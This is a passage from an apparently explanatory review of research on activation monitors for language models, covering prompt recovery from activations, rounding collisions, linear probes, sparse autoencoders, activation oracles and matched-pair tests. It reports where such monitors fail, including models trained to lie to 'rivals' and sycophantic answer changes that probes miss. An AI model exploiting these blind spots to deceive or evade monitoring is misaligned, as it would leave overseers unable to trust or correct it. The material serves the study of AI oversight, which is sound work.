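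Neither search concentrated on the pairs that should worry a monitor's designer most, which are long prompts that are identical except for one word hundreds of tokens from the end. For example, a description of the system an agent is working on might contain "test" instead of "production". Such pairs would be a harder test than those in either search. The first search compared random web pages, which differ in almost every word. In the second, the prompts differ only in their last token, but that token's own vector goes directly into the state under comparison.

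Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded the *weights* of several models to 8 or 4 bits, a common way to save memory, and again found no collisions. They say this rounding more than doubles the minimum distance between states, but their numbers don't support that as a general claim. They give two different last-layer minimums for Llama-3.1-8B without rounding, 0.620 and 1.274. In the rounding experiment, which uses the second figure, 4-bit weights raise the minimum from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama, a factor of 1.8, and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral, a factor of 1.5. Only in the third model, Phi-4-mini, does the minimum more than double. A larger distance could also just mean that the vectors became longer.

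### Recovering the prompt from its activations

If no two prompts produce the same activations, the activations identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SipIt, which recovers text from the activations at all positions of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens there until one produces a matching activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position, and so on to the end.

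They tested the algorithm on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using the smallest GPT-2 model. It recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds. A version that tried tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes, because it did not use gradients to pick promising candidates. The algorithm also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts in a test on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. It still works when the activations contain some noise, if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

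SipIt needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. With these, it can recover a 20-token GPT-2 prompt in at most about a million trials (20 positions times 50,257 tokens). Testing every possible prompt against the last-token state alone would take about 10⁹⁴ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies recovery from the last layer's states at all positions, also treats the problem as one with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

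A company that stores activations to run new probes on them later may be storing its users' words in recoverable form, even if it deletes the prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection rules should apply to activations and prompts.

But exact recovery is little evidence of how well a monitor can work. SipIt tries some text, runs the model on it and checks whether the activations match, without interpreting them. Once it has found the prompt, somebody still has to decide whether that prompt describes a dangerous situation.

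### How far apart the states are

A monitor needs activations that are well separated, not just distinct. To compare separation across layers, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* measures the distance from each prompt's activation vector to its nearest neighbor in a large sample, then takes the 1st percentile of these distances. It divides this value by the average length of the layer's activation vectors to correct for their growth with depth.

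In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch for the paper, this normalized margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout training, meaning that for 99% of prompts, the nearest other prompt was at least about a fifth of a typical vector length away. Training did not keep pushing the prompts closer together, although the halving example suggested it might. In larger models from the Llama and Qwen families, the normalized margin was also fairly stable across layers and across prompt lengths from 16 to 512 tokens.

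The paper also divides the distance between two states by the number of positions where their prompts' tokens differ. This ratio falls as the prompts get longer, especially in the larger models. The paper interprets this to mean that each changed token moves the state less when the context is long.

That may be true, but the measurement probably exaggerates it. The paper calculates the ratio from random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position. If two such texts are equally far apart at 16 tokens and at 512, the ratio is still about 32 times smaller at 512 because the paper divides the distance by a larger number. To find out how much one changed word matters in a long prompt, researchers would have to compare prompts that differ only in that word.

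### Rounding activations to 4 bits

A set of activations can also tolerate any distortion that moves each state by less than half the separation margin. Two states a distance m apart can't meet if each moves by less than m/2, but if each can move by m/2, both can land on the midpoint.

We can use this to work out when it is safe to round activations, which saves space when storing them. Suppose we round every number in a vector of d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ. Each number moves by at most δ/2, so the whole vector moves by at most √d·δ/2. Rounding therefore cannot cause a collision if

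δ < m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64. If the largest absolute value in a layer's activations is R, then 8-bit rounding has a step of 2R/255, and the guarantee holds when the margin is more than about 0.5R. With 4-bit rounding, the step is 2R/15, and the margin must exceed about 8.5R.

The experiment's results were consistent with this calculation. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the sampled prompts produced no collisions in the original 16-bit format or after 8-bit rounding, but 4-bit rounding made 1,713 pairs collide, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding method was crude, since one unusually large number in a layer makes the rounding step larger for all the others. According to the paper, more careful methods should cause fewer collisions. Since the 16-bit activations had no collisions, the ones that the counting argument implies at that precision must be rare among ordinary texts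 of this length.

These results are compatible with those of Nikolaou and colleagues, who found no collisions with 4-bit weights. A network with rounded weights is slightly different but still computes its activations in finer steps, whereas rounding the activations themselves merges nearby values. An operator who compresses stored activations this heavily could therefore erase a distinction that was present in the running model.

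### Similar words in the same sentence

The searches above mostly compared unrelated texts. Jaiswal and colleagues compared sentences that differed in a single token, which they made by putting pairs of related words into the same templates. The pairs included years such as 1847 and 1851, the drug names "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", and "their" and "there". The activations for such words moved apart only in the last few layers, and for numbers the distance was still small in the final layer.

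Jaiswal and colleagues think rare tokens are especially prone to this because they appear so seldom in training. They estimate that the rarest tokens appear about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text, while the most common appear more than a billion times. A rare token's starting vector therefore gets few corrections and stays noisy. If the surrounding words are also the same, the network has little information to tell two such tokens apart.

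Jaiswal and colleagues measured raw distances, though, which may make the middle layers look worse at separating prompts than they are. Two activations that are 0.5 apart in a layer where vectors have length 1 are as far apart, relative to vector length, as two that are 50 apart in a layer where vectors have length 100. On a single color scale, however, the first pair looks almost identical and the second looks far apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports that vectors often grow sharply in the last few layers of the models it studied. This growth could explain some of the separation that Jaiswal and colleagues observed in late layers.

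You also can't tell from raw distance whether a probe could separate "ibuprofen" from "acetaminophen". That depends on how much activations ordinarily vary in the direction between the two, as in the earlier example of Gaussian clouds.

### Long, repetitive text

*Transformers need glasses!*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, gives the best-known case of nearly identical states. Its theorem about a repeated final token assumes information about position fades with distance. Attention is a weighted average, so each additional copy of the same token changes the result less than the previous one.

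Suppose a prompt consists of one special token followed by n copies of the token "1", and attention spreads its weight equally. The special token gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). Adding another "1" to the end changes that weight to 1/(n + 2). The two weights differ by about 0.008 for n = 10, 0.0001 for n = 100, and 0.000001 for n = 1,000. They are never equal, so this doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem. But in the common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. When the model adds a much smaller difference to a number of that size, the sum often rounds back to the original number.

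In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the states for two such sequences was close to the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. With random digits instead, the states took longer to converge but still moved closer together as the sequences grew. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the prompt included a hint to check carefully.

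Those models are now old, and later measurements look more reassuring. Nikolaou and colleagues tested prompts of up to about 500 tokens. They found that in GPT-2, the minimum distance between the activations of different prompts rises with prompt length and then levels off, and that the normalized margins in Llama and Qwen are also fairly stable. However, these measurements used ordinary text, in which two prompts differ in many places. We can't tell from them what happens when an agent reads thousands of nearly identical lines from a server log and only one shows that something has gone wrong.

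### Whether a failed probe can mean missing information

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct if the prompt contains the information, the probe reads the last-token state, and the arithmetic is exact. If any of these conditions is not met, the information can be missing.

The prompt may not contain the answer, as with the backup tool, or the probe may read activations from a position before the relevant words. Rounding can also remove a difference that exact arithmetic would have kept, as it did for the 1,713 colliding pairs.

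For ordinary prompts of a few hundred tokens in a 16-bit format, though, the evidence mostly supports Nikolaou and colleagues. If the prompt contains the relevant fact and a probe on the last-token state fails, the likely reason is that the probe can't read the information, though rounding could still have erased a difference in one distant word. Researchers can check a particular pair by running both prompts and comparing the activations. If the two vectors are identical bit for bit, no probe at that layer and position can tell the prompts apart. If they differ, it is worth running each prompt several times to check that the difference is larger than the hardware noise.

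### Why an unrestricted decoder can read anything

Because injectivity makes it easy to show that information is present, its presence alone tells us almost nothing about a model. If we label each of 20 prompts by flipping a coin, there are about a million possible sets of labels. Since all 20 last-token states are different, a decoder can get every label right for any of these sets by looking up each state in a table. The same is true for any other property of the prompts, such as whether they contain an even number of letters.

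A decoder can also compute things that the model has not. Suppose a prompt contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The last-token state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the primes. In principle, an unrestricted decoder could therefore recover the number from a first-layer activation and factor it, even if the model had computed nothing about the primes.

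According to Nikolaou and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective if we consider the activations at all positions together. Some decoder could therefore use an untrained network's activations to pick out every lie in a given set of transcripts, even though the network has learned nothing about honesty. This means that the existence of such a decoder for a trained model can't be evidence that the model represents honesty.

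Testing on new prompts exposes the lookup table, because the first 20 coin flips don't help it predict the next one, but not the factoring decoder, which works just as well on new numbers. To rule out a decoder that does the factoring itself, researchers have to limit how much it can compute. A linear probe is far too simple to factor a number. If a probe could reliably predict from the activations for new numbers whether the smaller prime ended in a 3, that would mean the network had already done most of the factoring.

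## Tests of whether the needed distinction is present and readable

To test whether activations contain a distinction that a monitor needs, researchers limit how powerful the method for reading them can be, then measure how much information about the distinction it can extract.

### Usable information and representational completeness

*Conditional probing* (2021) measures usable information with a quantity called V-information, where V is a class of readers, such as all linear probes. For a property Y and activations R,

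usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any reader in the class can reach when guessing Y without the activations, and H_V(Y | R) is the lowest with them. For a balanced yes/no property, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average surprise of 0.4 bits, the activations hold 0.6 bits that linear probes can use. In the earlier coin-flip example, the extra number the layer stored raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1.

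An operator who can already read the text wants to know what the activations add. *Conditional probing* measures this by comparing a probe that gets only a baseline, such as the words, with one that gets both the baseline and the activations. The comparison can reveal useful information in the activations even if a probe on the activations alone does worse than one on the text, because the two probes may classify different cases correctly.

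Usable information is an average, so it can be high even if a monitor can't distinguish the one pair of situations that matters most. Representational completeness is a stricter standard that requires the activations a monitor reads to keep, in readable form, every distinction its task needs. To apply it, we specify the activations, the class of readers and the pairs of situations that the monitor must treat differently. The activations are complete for the task if a single reader from the class can separate all of those pairs with an acceptable error rate. Testing can show that they are incomplete by finding one pair that no reader in the class can separate, but it can't show that they are complete while any of the required pairs remain untested.

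Researchers who work on monitors don't appear to have an agreed definition of a sufficient representation. *Logic and theory of representation* (2023) calls a representational system complete if it can represent everything it is meant to represent, but a monitor also needs the content to be readable. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*. They separate representation insufficiency, in which good data show that a representation fails to capture some relevant structure, from data insufficiency, in which the data are too poor to test whether it does. Their framework is purely conceptual so far, but it rests on a sensible warning that if a probe keeps failing on one group of cases, the labels for that group may be wrong.

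### A small model and three failed logins

A forum post from August 2026 describes an experiment in which the average result was good even though a distinction was missing. The experiment used an invented login system. Users can always read, but they can write only after logging in. Three failed login attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures. A session is in one of six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, processed about 4,000 artificial sessions of tool calls and results. The current state never appeared in the transcripts, and the third failed attempt produced the same error message as the first two.

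A linear probe on the activations after each event identified the correct state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words of the transcript and 20% for always guessing the most common state. The probe's predictions also depended on the order of events. In cases where the same events in a different order would lead to a different state, any method that ignores order can be right at most 60.4% of the time. The probe was right in 80.8% of these cases and the word classifier in 53%.

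The baseline word classifier counted words and ignored their order, so beating it does not show that activations are better than text. The transcript determines the state, so a short program that stepped through the events would be right every time.

One control repeated the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, which scored much lower and got worse with depth. So the original probe was relying on something the model had learned, not just on traces of the words that any network would pass along. A second control trained probes on meaningless labels that depended only on how the transcripts were phrased. These probes did well in the early layers, which suggests that a probe there can memorize templates. The analysis therefore moved to layer 18, even though layer 4 gave the best accuracy.

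The probe had trouble counting failures. It recognized "logged in" and "zero failures" about 96% of the time but "two failures" only 70% of the time, mostly because it confused "two failures" with "locked". When it had to choose between just these two states in cases that depend on order, it was right 50.8% of the time. No layer gave meaningfully better results, and stating the rules in the prompt raised the figure only to 56%. A monitor meant to warn that an agent is about to try a locked account would be useless here, despite the 88.6% accuracy.

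### Whether the count is "not stored"

The evidence supports only the claim that linear probes on one position at a time can't read the failure count in the hard cases, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the model doesn't store the count. Because transformers are almost surely injective, a powerful enough decoder could in principle recover the transcript from the last-token state and count the failures itself. The model could also look back at the earlier error messages and count them when it needed the number. It never needed the number in this experiment, because it only read the sessions and never had to act.

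The post's figures also suggest that some trace of the count is readable. Right after a failed attempt, the probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time and "locked" 59% of the time. If it could not tell the two states apart, it would give each answer equally often in both, and the two rates would add up to at most 100%, not 141%. These figures include easier sessions, in which the total number of failures is enough to determine the state, so the probe may have read a rough tally or the length of the session without detecting resets.

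The probe recognized "two failures" less often after uneventful turns, only 34% of the time after two to four of them and 10% after five to eight. It mislabeled most of the others as "locked". Its accuracy on locked accounts rose to as much as 96%. The authors take this to mean that the model becomes more certain of the lockout as time passes. But long quiet stretches may have followed lockouts more often in the training sessions, in which case the probe could have learned to use the length of the stretch. Sessions with equally long stretches in both states would distinguish between these explanations.

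### The split-half check

A probe may make an error because the model holds a definite but wrong count, or because the model holds no count and the probe is guessing. To test this, the authors trained two new probes on separate halves of the transcripts and compared their answers in the cases that the original probe had got wrong. If the activations contained a definite wrong state, both probes should have found it. They agreed only 34% of the time overall, and at most 62% of the time for any pair of confused states. The original probe had been 79% to 93% confident in these errors, so a probe's confidence is not evidence that the model has a definite belief.

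The check takes minutes and is worth running, but it can make agreement look too low or too high. Each new probe has only half the training data, so it is noisier and agreement falls. If both halves contain the same shortcut, such as the quiet stretches, agreement rises for a reason unrelated to the model's beliefs. The drift toward "locked" is also hard to explain as pure guessing, because two probes that shared the drift should have agreed more often.

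The check would miss some wrong counts. Suppose the model always counted one failure too few. A probe trained on the true states would learn to map the model's representation of "one" to "two" and would make no errors. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about people who wear glasses that flip the image. Their visual systems carry as much information about a scene as anyone else's, but the wearers reach to the wrong side. Researchers have to look at what the system does with its representation to find a consistent error like this.

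### Counting and tracking in larger models

Larger models can count further, but they also lose track eventually. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a list contained. The limits they could determine had a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Three failed logins are far below the median, so the failure of Qwen2.5-1.5B may not carry over to larger models. But counting identical items may be easier than counting failed logins, because the list has no resets or unrelated events between items.

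Dai and Fan then used linear probes on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Below each model's limit, a probe on the final token's early-layer activations gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. At the last layer, this share was 20 to 50 percentage points lower. Beyond the limit, no probe gave the exact count. In five of the six models, the early-layer estimate still rose with the true count, at 30% to 50% of the rate below the limit, while the last-layer estimate fell as the true count rose.

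A monitor on the early layers could therefore recover the approximate true count even when the model gave a wrong answer. That would make it useful for tracking the state of the world but poorly suited to predicting what the model will do.

To test whether the models used the readable count, Dai and Fan moved the final token's activation along the probe's direction to represent another number. The answer stayed the same at almost every place they tried. Replacing the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt did make the model produce the first token of that prompt's answer. In three of the models, shifting the count in the middle layers across the items' positions also changed the answer. The models therefore mostly did not use the count at the final token, even though the probe could read it there.

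A model can encode a property without relying on it, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats successful decoding as a first check. According to *Representation biases* (2025), many researchers accept something as a representation only if they can decode it reliably and it has a causal effect. A monitor can work without the causal effect as long as the signal and the behavior occur together, but then nothing ensures that they still will when conditions change.

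A probe fitted at one position may also fail at others. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) used a separate linear probe at each position to read how often certain inputs had occurred so far. The paper notes that good results from these probes do not show that one probe would work at every position. An operator monitoring an agent over thousands of tokens can't fit a new probe for each one.

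Models can also learn to track part of a state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. Some of the models first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of all possible orders, and then narrowed down the rest. A probe that detected only whether the number was even or odd could distinguish any two orders that are one swap apart, but no two orders that are two swaps apart. Its measured accuracy would therefore depend on which pairs the researchers tested.

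### Histories that call for different next steps

Automata theory, which studies simple abstract machines, gives a precise rule for deciding which histories a monitor should treat as different. Two histories lead to different states if at least one continuation would get a different verdict after one than after the other, and to the same state otherwise. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a machine that accepts strings of 0s and 1s if they contain an even number of 1s. The machine rejects 10110, which has three 1s, but would accept it with another 1 added. All strings with an odd number of 1s lead to the same state, however different they look.

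In the login system, "two failures" and "locked" are different states because another login attempt is allowed in the first but not the second. The distinction therefore matters regardless of how a model represents it.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues turned the idea into two tests of generative models, which *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) summarizes. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. For example, a new session should be interchangeable with one that had a failed attempt followed by a login and a logout. A model that treats every wording of the same session as a new situation would fail this test. The distinction test checks whether a model allows different continuations after histories that end in different states. A model that has merged "two failures" with "locked" would fail it.

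Both tests use only the model's outputs, so they are weak evidence of what a monitor can detect. A model might pass by looking up the earlier error messages when it has to decide, while a probe that reads an earlier position doesn't detect the distinction. It might also fail even though a probe can still read the distinction. For example, Dai and Fan's models gave wrong totals while their early layers still tracked the size of the count.

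The original tests also require the true system to have finitely many states. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) drops this requirement, so it also covers systems such as nested brackets, which can be any depth. It tests whether a model is *sound*, meaning that its next step is valid after any valid history, by searching for sequences that make the model break a rule. But a sound model may still merge states. In the login system, reading is always allowed, so a model that always reads would be sound without tracking anything.

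A test that looks only one step ahead can also miss a difference between states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for longer-range differences in the activations. It used long strings of letters generated by hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each move. The best possible predictor keeps a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Two belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next letter but different ones for later letters.

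Six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, processed strings of 20,000 letters. Linear probes on the last quarter of each string recovered the belief states with a peak R² (the share of variation a probe explains) between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and process. Probes trained on shuffled belief states did very badly. In the processes where theory predicts a difference, the real probes also recovered more than the next-letter probabilities could account for. In one family of processes, the belief state and the next-letter probabilities are linearly equivalent, so linear probing cannot separate the two. The researchers knew about this case of label aliasing in advance and used the family as a control.

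They also checked whether the models used the information the probes found. Replacing the belief state with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, while edits that preserved the correct belief worsened them only slightly.

These results are much better than those on counting, but the task is easier. In a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that looks back only three to five letters. New letters keep correcting the model's estimate, whereas nothing later in a login session indicates that the second failure happened 40 turns ago.

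### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Some monitors read activations that have been simplified by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret these entries, but the sum never matches the activation exactly. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the activations' variation it reproduces, but it can score high and still omit the part a monitor needs.

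Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first varies with a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to danger. The second is near +1 in dangerous cases and near −1 in harmless ones, with a spread of 0.25 around each value. A reconstruction that copies the first number exactly and always sets the second to 0 reproduces about 99% of the variance. A probe on the original activation would almost always be right, but a probe on the reconstruction would do no better than chance.

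Real models can have a milder form of this problem. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained a probe on GPT-2 to detect tokens that the model predicts badly. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the direction in which the activations vary most (cosine 0.002), and sparse autoencoders partially obscured the signal.

However, in one comparison of monitoring methods, probes that used sparse autoencoders beat probes on raw activations when the monitor could not use extra computation on each case. Dictionary entries may make some concepts easier to learn from a few examples, even if the dictionary drops other information. To check whether the autoencoder keeps a particular distinction, a designer can train one probe on the reconstruction and another on the original activation minus the reconstruction. If only the second probe can separate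 the two situations, the autoencoder has dropped the information the monitor needs.

Other ways of compressing a model's internal states have the same problem. *SemanticFold* (2026) shortens the sequence of states that a model works from. On 50 prompts, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B produced text with no mechanical faults, but its first token matched the original model's in only 31 cases and its full continuation in 9. The paper concludes that none of its measures of what survives compression, including how well a linear probe can read the states, can replace the others.

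### Activation oracles and text inversion

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. One could ask it whether the other model is unsure about something without first collecting labeled examples. But even a correct answer may only reflect nearby words that the oracle recovered from the activations, since about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for the best-known oracles involve identifying words before or after a given position. For example, if the text mentions modular arithmetic, the oracle may report that the model is uncertain about that topic only because it recovered those words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this *text inversion*. It tested publicly released oracles on three tasks where text inversion can't help, and they performed at or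 near chance on all three.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the same work, gives the details. In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had started writing the answer. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8,369. In another, it had to recognize when a model had changed its answer to please the user without mentioning the user in its reasoning. The oracle's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60. An ordinary probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers measured this on the probe's training examples, so its AUROC on new examples is probably lower.

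The third task comes closest to the problem of near-identical situations. The researchers gave a model 25 pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a crucial fact missing. They took neutral phrases from the model's reasoning about the complete puzzle, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle received activations for the same words both times, but the model had read different puzzles. The oracle gave the same verdict for both puzzles in 53 of 54 cases. It also claimed that information was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

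The activations almost certainly differed, since the earlier text did. The test doesn't show whether the difference was readable at those words, because the researchers didn't report an ordinary probe on the same activations. If a probe had separated the pairs, the oracle would clearly be at fault, but if it had failed too, those words might have been a bad place to look for the difference.

Oracles can also answer correctly without reading the activations, because they are capable language models themselves. In tests on politically censored facts, an oracle answered at least as well without activations as with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* therefore recommends that evaluations always include a run without activations. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. For example, they detected a weak artificial "pirate" signal in the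 activations before it showed up in the model's text. The paper describes the oracles' problems as fixable. The same two checks would suit natural language autoencoders and other methods that describe activations in words.

### What the original computation adds

A monitor might also succeed without any trace of how the original answer came about, because a model can reread the transcript and work out what happened. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original trace matters. They asked four open models to judge who was in the wrong in anecdotes from online forums, with a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to tell whether a model that agreed with the hint would have answered differently without it.

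Their monitors were small sets of extra weights rather than linear probes. Each was added to the model and switched on only after the conversation ended, and it could use everything the model had computed during the conversation. As a check, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, leaving the text unchanged. The monitor could distinguish addition from subtraction, so it could read information present only in the activations.

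They then trained other monitors on altered versions of each conversation to predict what the model had done in the original. One version paraphrased the user's message. Another kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single message. A third kept the words and the format but added a system prompt, a general instruction at the start. The last column of the table shows a baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative in the original run.

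| Model | Original | Added system prompt | Single message | Paraphrase | Answer preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The original computation gave the highest AUROC in every model, but by no more than 0.014 over the best altered version. Such a small gain in ranking can still matter at a strict threshold. Under the earlier bell-curve model, raising the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.97 increases the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from about 56% to 63%.

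All the monitors used activations from the same model, which had processed almost the same words with the same weights, so these results don't show that reading the text is nearly as good as reading activations. Most of the signal came from how this model responds to this text, and a rerun reproduces most of that. A different model might respond differently.

In some of the hardest cases, the model followed the hint under both the original wording and the paraphrase, but without the hint its answer depended on the wording. Every monitor did worse on these cases, and the AUROC of the answer-preference baseline was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitors with access to the original computation again did best on average in all four models, often by a wider margin than before. The gain from this access may differ for agents that work on long tasks, because all answers here were a single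 token and the models wrote no reasoning.

### The same monitor on different models

A distinction that is readable in one model may not be readable in another of the same size. Carmichael measured this using how badly a model predicts each next token, a target unrelated to deception. Much of a probe's signal about this error is just the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output. Carmichael therefore calculated the correlation between the probe's score and the prediction error that remains after accounting for the top token's probability and the activation vector's length. In GPT-2, these adjustments reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed 60% of the correlation on average.

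The remaining score varied widely between models. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B and 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, although both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. More flexible probes also failed to recover a strong signal in a smaller Llama model with a similarly low score. Llama 3.1 8B scored low even though Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in it.

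The contrast is also evidence against the claim in the paper's title. If two models with the same basic architecture differ this much, architecture alone can't determine the result. The models differ in training data and many other details, and the comparison can't show which of these differences matter.

The Pythia family of models allows a better-controlled comparison because its members share the same training data and a similar training procedure. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 heads ended with correlations of about 0.10, while six other designs ended between 0.21 and 0.38. No other design in the family had either 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell whether the layer count, the head count, or the combination matters.

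The signal was present early in training, but the correlation in the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.314 after 1,000 steps to 0.106 by the end, even as the model became better at predicting text. A similar model with 1 billion parameters also lost the signal midway but then recovered to 0.246. Carmichael says that training erased the signal. Another possible explanation is that the larger model learned to use the information in its predictions. If a model's output probabilities already reflect everything its activations reveal about the next token, a probe can't predict its errors any better than those probabilities do.

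In practice, the difference between the models was modest. When the probe flagged 10% of tokens, the errors it caught that a confidence monitor had missed at the same rate made up 11.4% of all errors in Mistral 7B and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, random flagging would catch 8.1% in GPT-2. The probe was also close to chance at detecting fluent falsehoods in three chat models, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568. Carmichael leaves open whether deception signals vary between models in the same way.

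## Experiments with matched pairs of situations

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference weakened the probe's signal. Test cases for monitors also often differ in several ways at once. If the lies in a test set are about politics and the honest answers are about cooking, a probe can score well by detecting the topic. A *matched pair* is two test cases built to be the same except for the one difference under study, so a monitor that tells them apart must be reacting to that difference or to something it causes.

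*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) states a small theorem about matched pairs. Suppose the right answer is B in one member of each pair and C in the other, and a decoder receives only information that is identical in both. The decoder must give the same answer for both members, so it is right at most once per pair and its accuracy can't exceed 50%. A decoder that reliably does better must be using something that differs within the pairs.

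If a pair counts as a success only when the decoder gets both members right, independent guessing succeeds 25% of the time. But a decoder that performs at chance may still tend to give the two members opposite answers, and it then gets both right half the time. When Sion simulated such a decoder, comparing its score with 25% produced a false positive every time. Sion therefore switched to scoring each case separately and comparing accuracy with 50%.

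### Truth for an ally, a lie for a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses matched pairs to study label aliasing. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the word "ally" or "rival". The model answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't rely on one letter always meaning 1.

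| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a developer has seen the model only when it was honest, and so fits a truth probe on just the two ally rows. The labels in the last two columns are identical in those rows, so the developer gets the same probe whichever label it was meant to detect.

On the rival rows, the AUROCs in the two columns always sum to one, because the secret bit and the prescribed answer are opposites there, so any pair of cases the probe ranks correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other. For example, the probe might give scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival cases in which the bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two in which it is 0. Taking one case from each group gives four possible pairs. As a detector of the secret bit, the probe ranks one pair correctly, for an AUROC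 of 0.25. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it ranks the other three correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75.

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B was trained with reinforcement learning to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals, until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe fitted on ally cases then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival cases, measured at the final layer across three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival cases together scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

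An AUROC of 0.006 is also far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the first probe's scores would raise its AUROC on rivals to 0.994 but make it wrong about allies. The second probe was trained to predict the bit correctly for both, and it can't have done so by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role. The secret bit is 1 when exactly one of "the prescribed answer is 1" and "the speaker is a rival" is true, and, as in the earlier coin-flip example, no linear probe can compute this pattern from those two inputs. So the final layer probably still carried the bit itself in some form. However, the paper gives the second probe's scores only for new rival cases, and a full check would also need new ally cases.

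Probes fitted on allies don't always fail this way. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B went through the same kind of training with different step and batch sizes. One learned to lie to rivals every time, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 on it. The other learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probe scored 0.815. The second model's answers to rivals were false 46.5% of the time because any constant answer is false about half the time, but that rate could be mistaken for occasional lying. The paper therefore recommends reporting a model's lying rate separately for each value of the true answer.

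This failure is a clear case of label aliasing, and new training examples fixed it without any change to the model. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many examples (700 against roughly 350). An operator might also be able to keep the old training data and read an earlier layer, since in the models whose layers the paper plots, ally-fitted probes that failed at the final layer scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. But there is no obvious way to choose the layer without rival examples, and an operator whose model has never been caught lying has no such examples.

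### When the prompt does not state the answer

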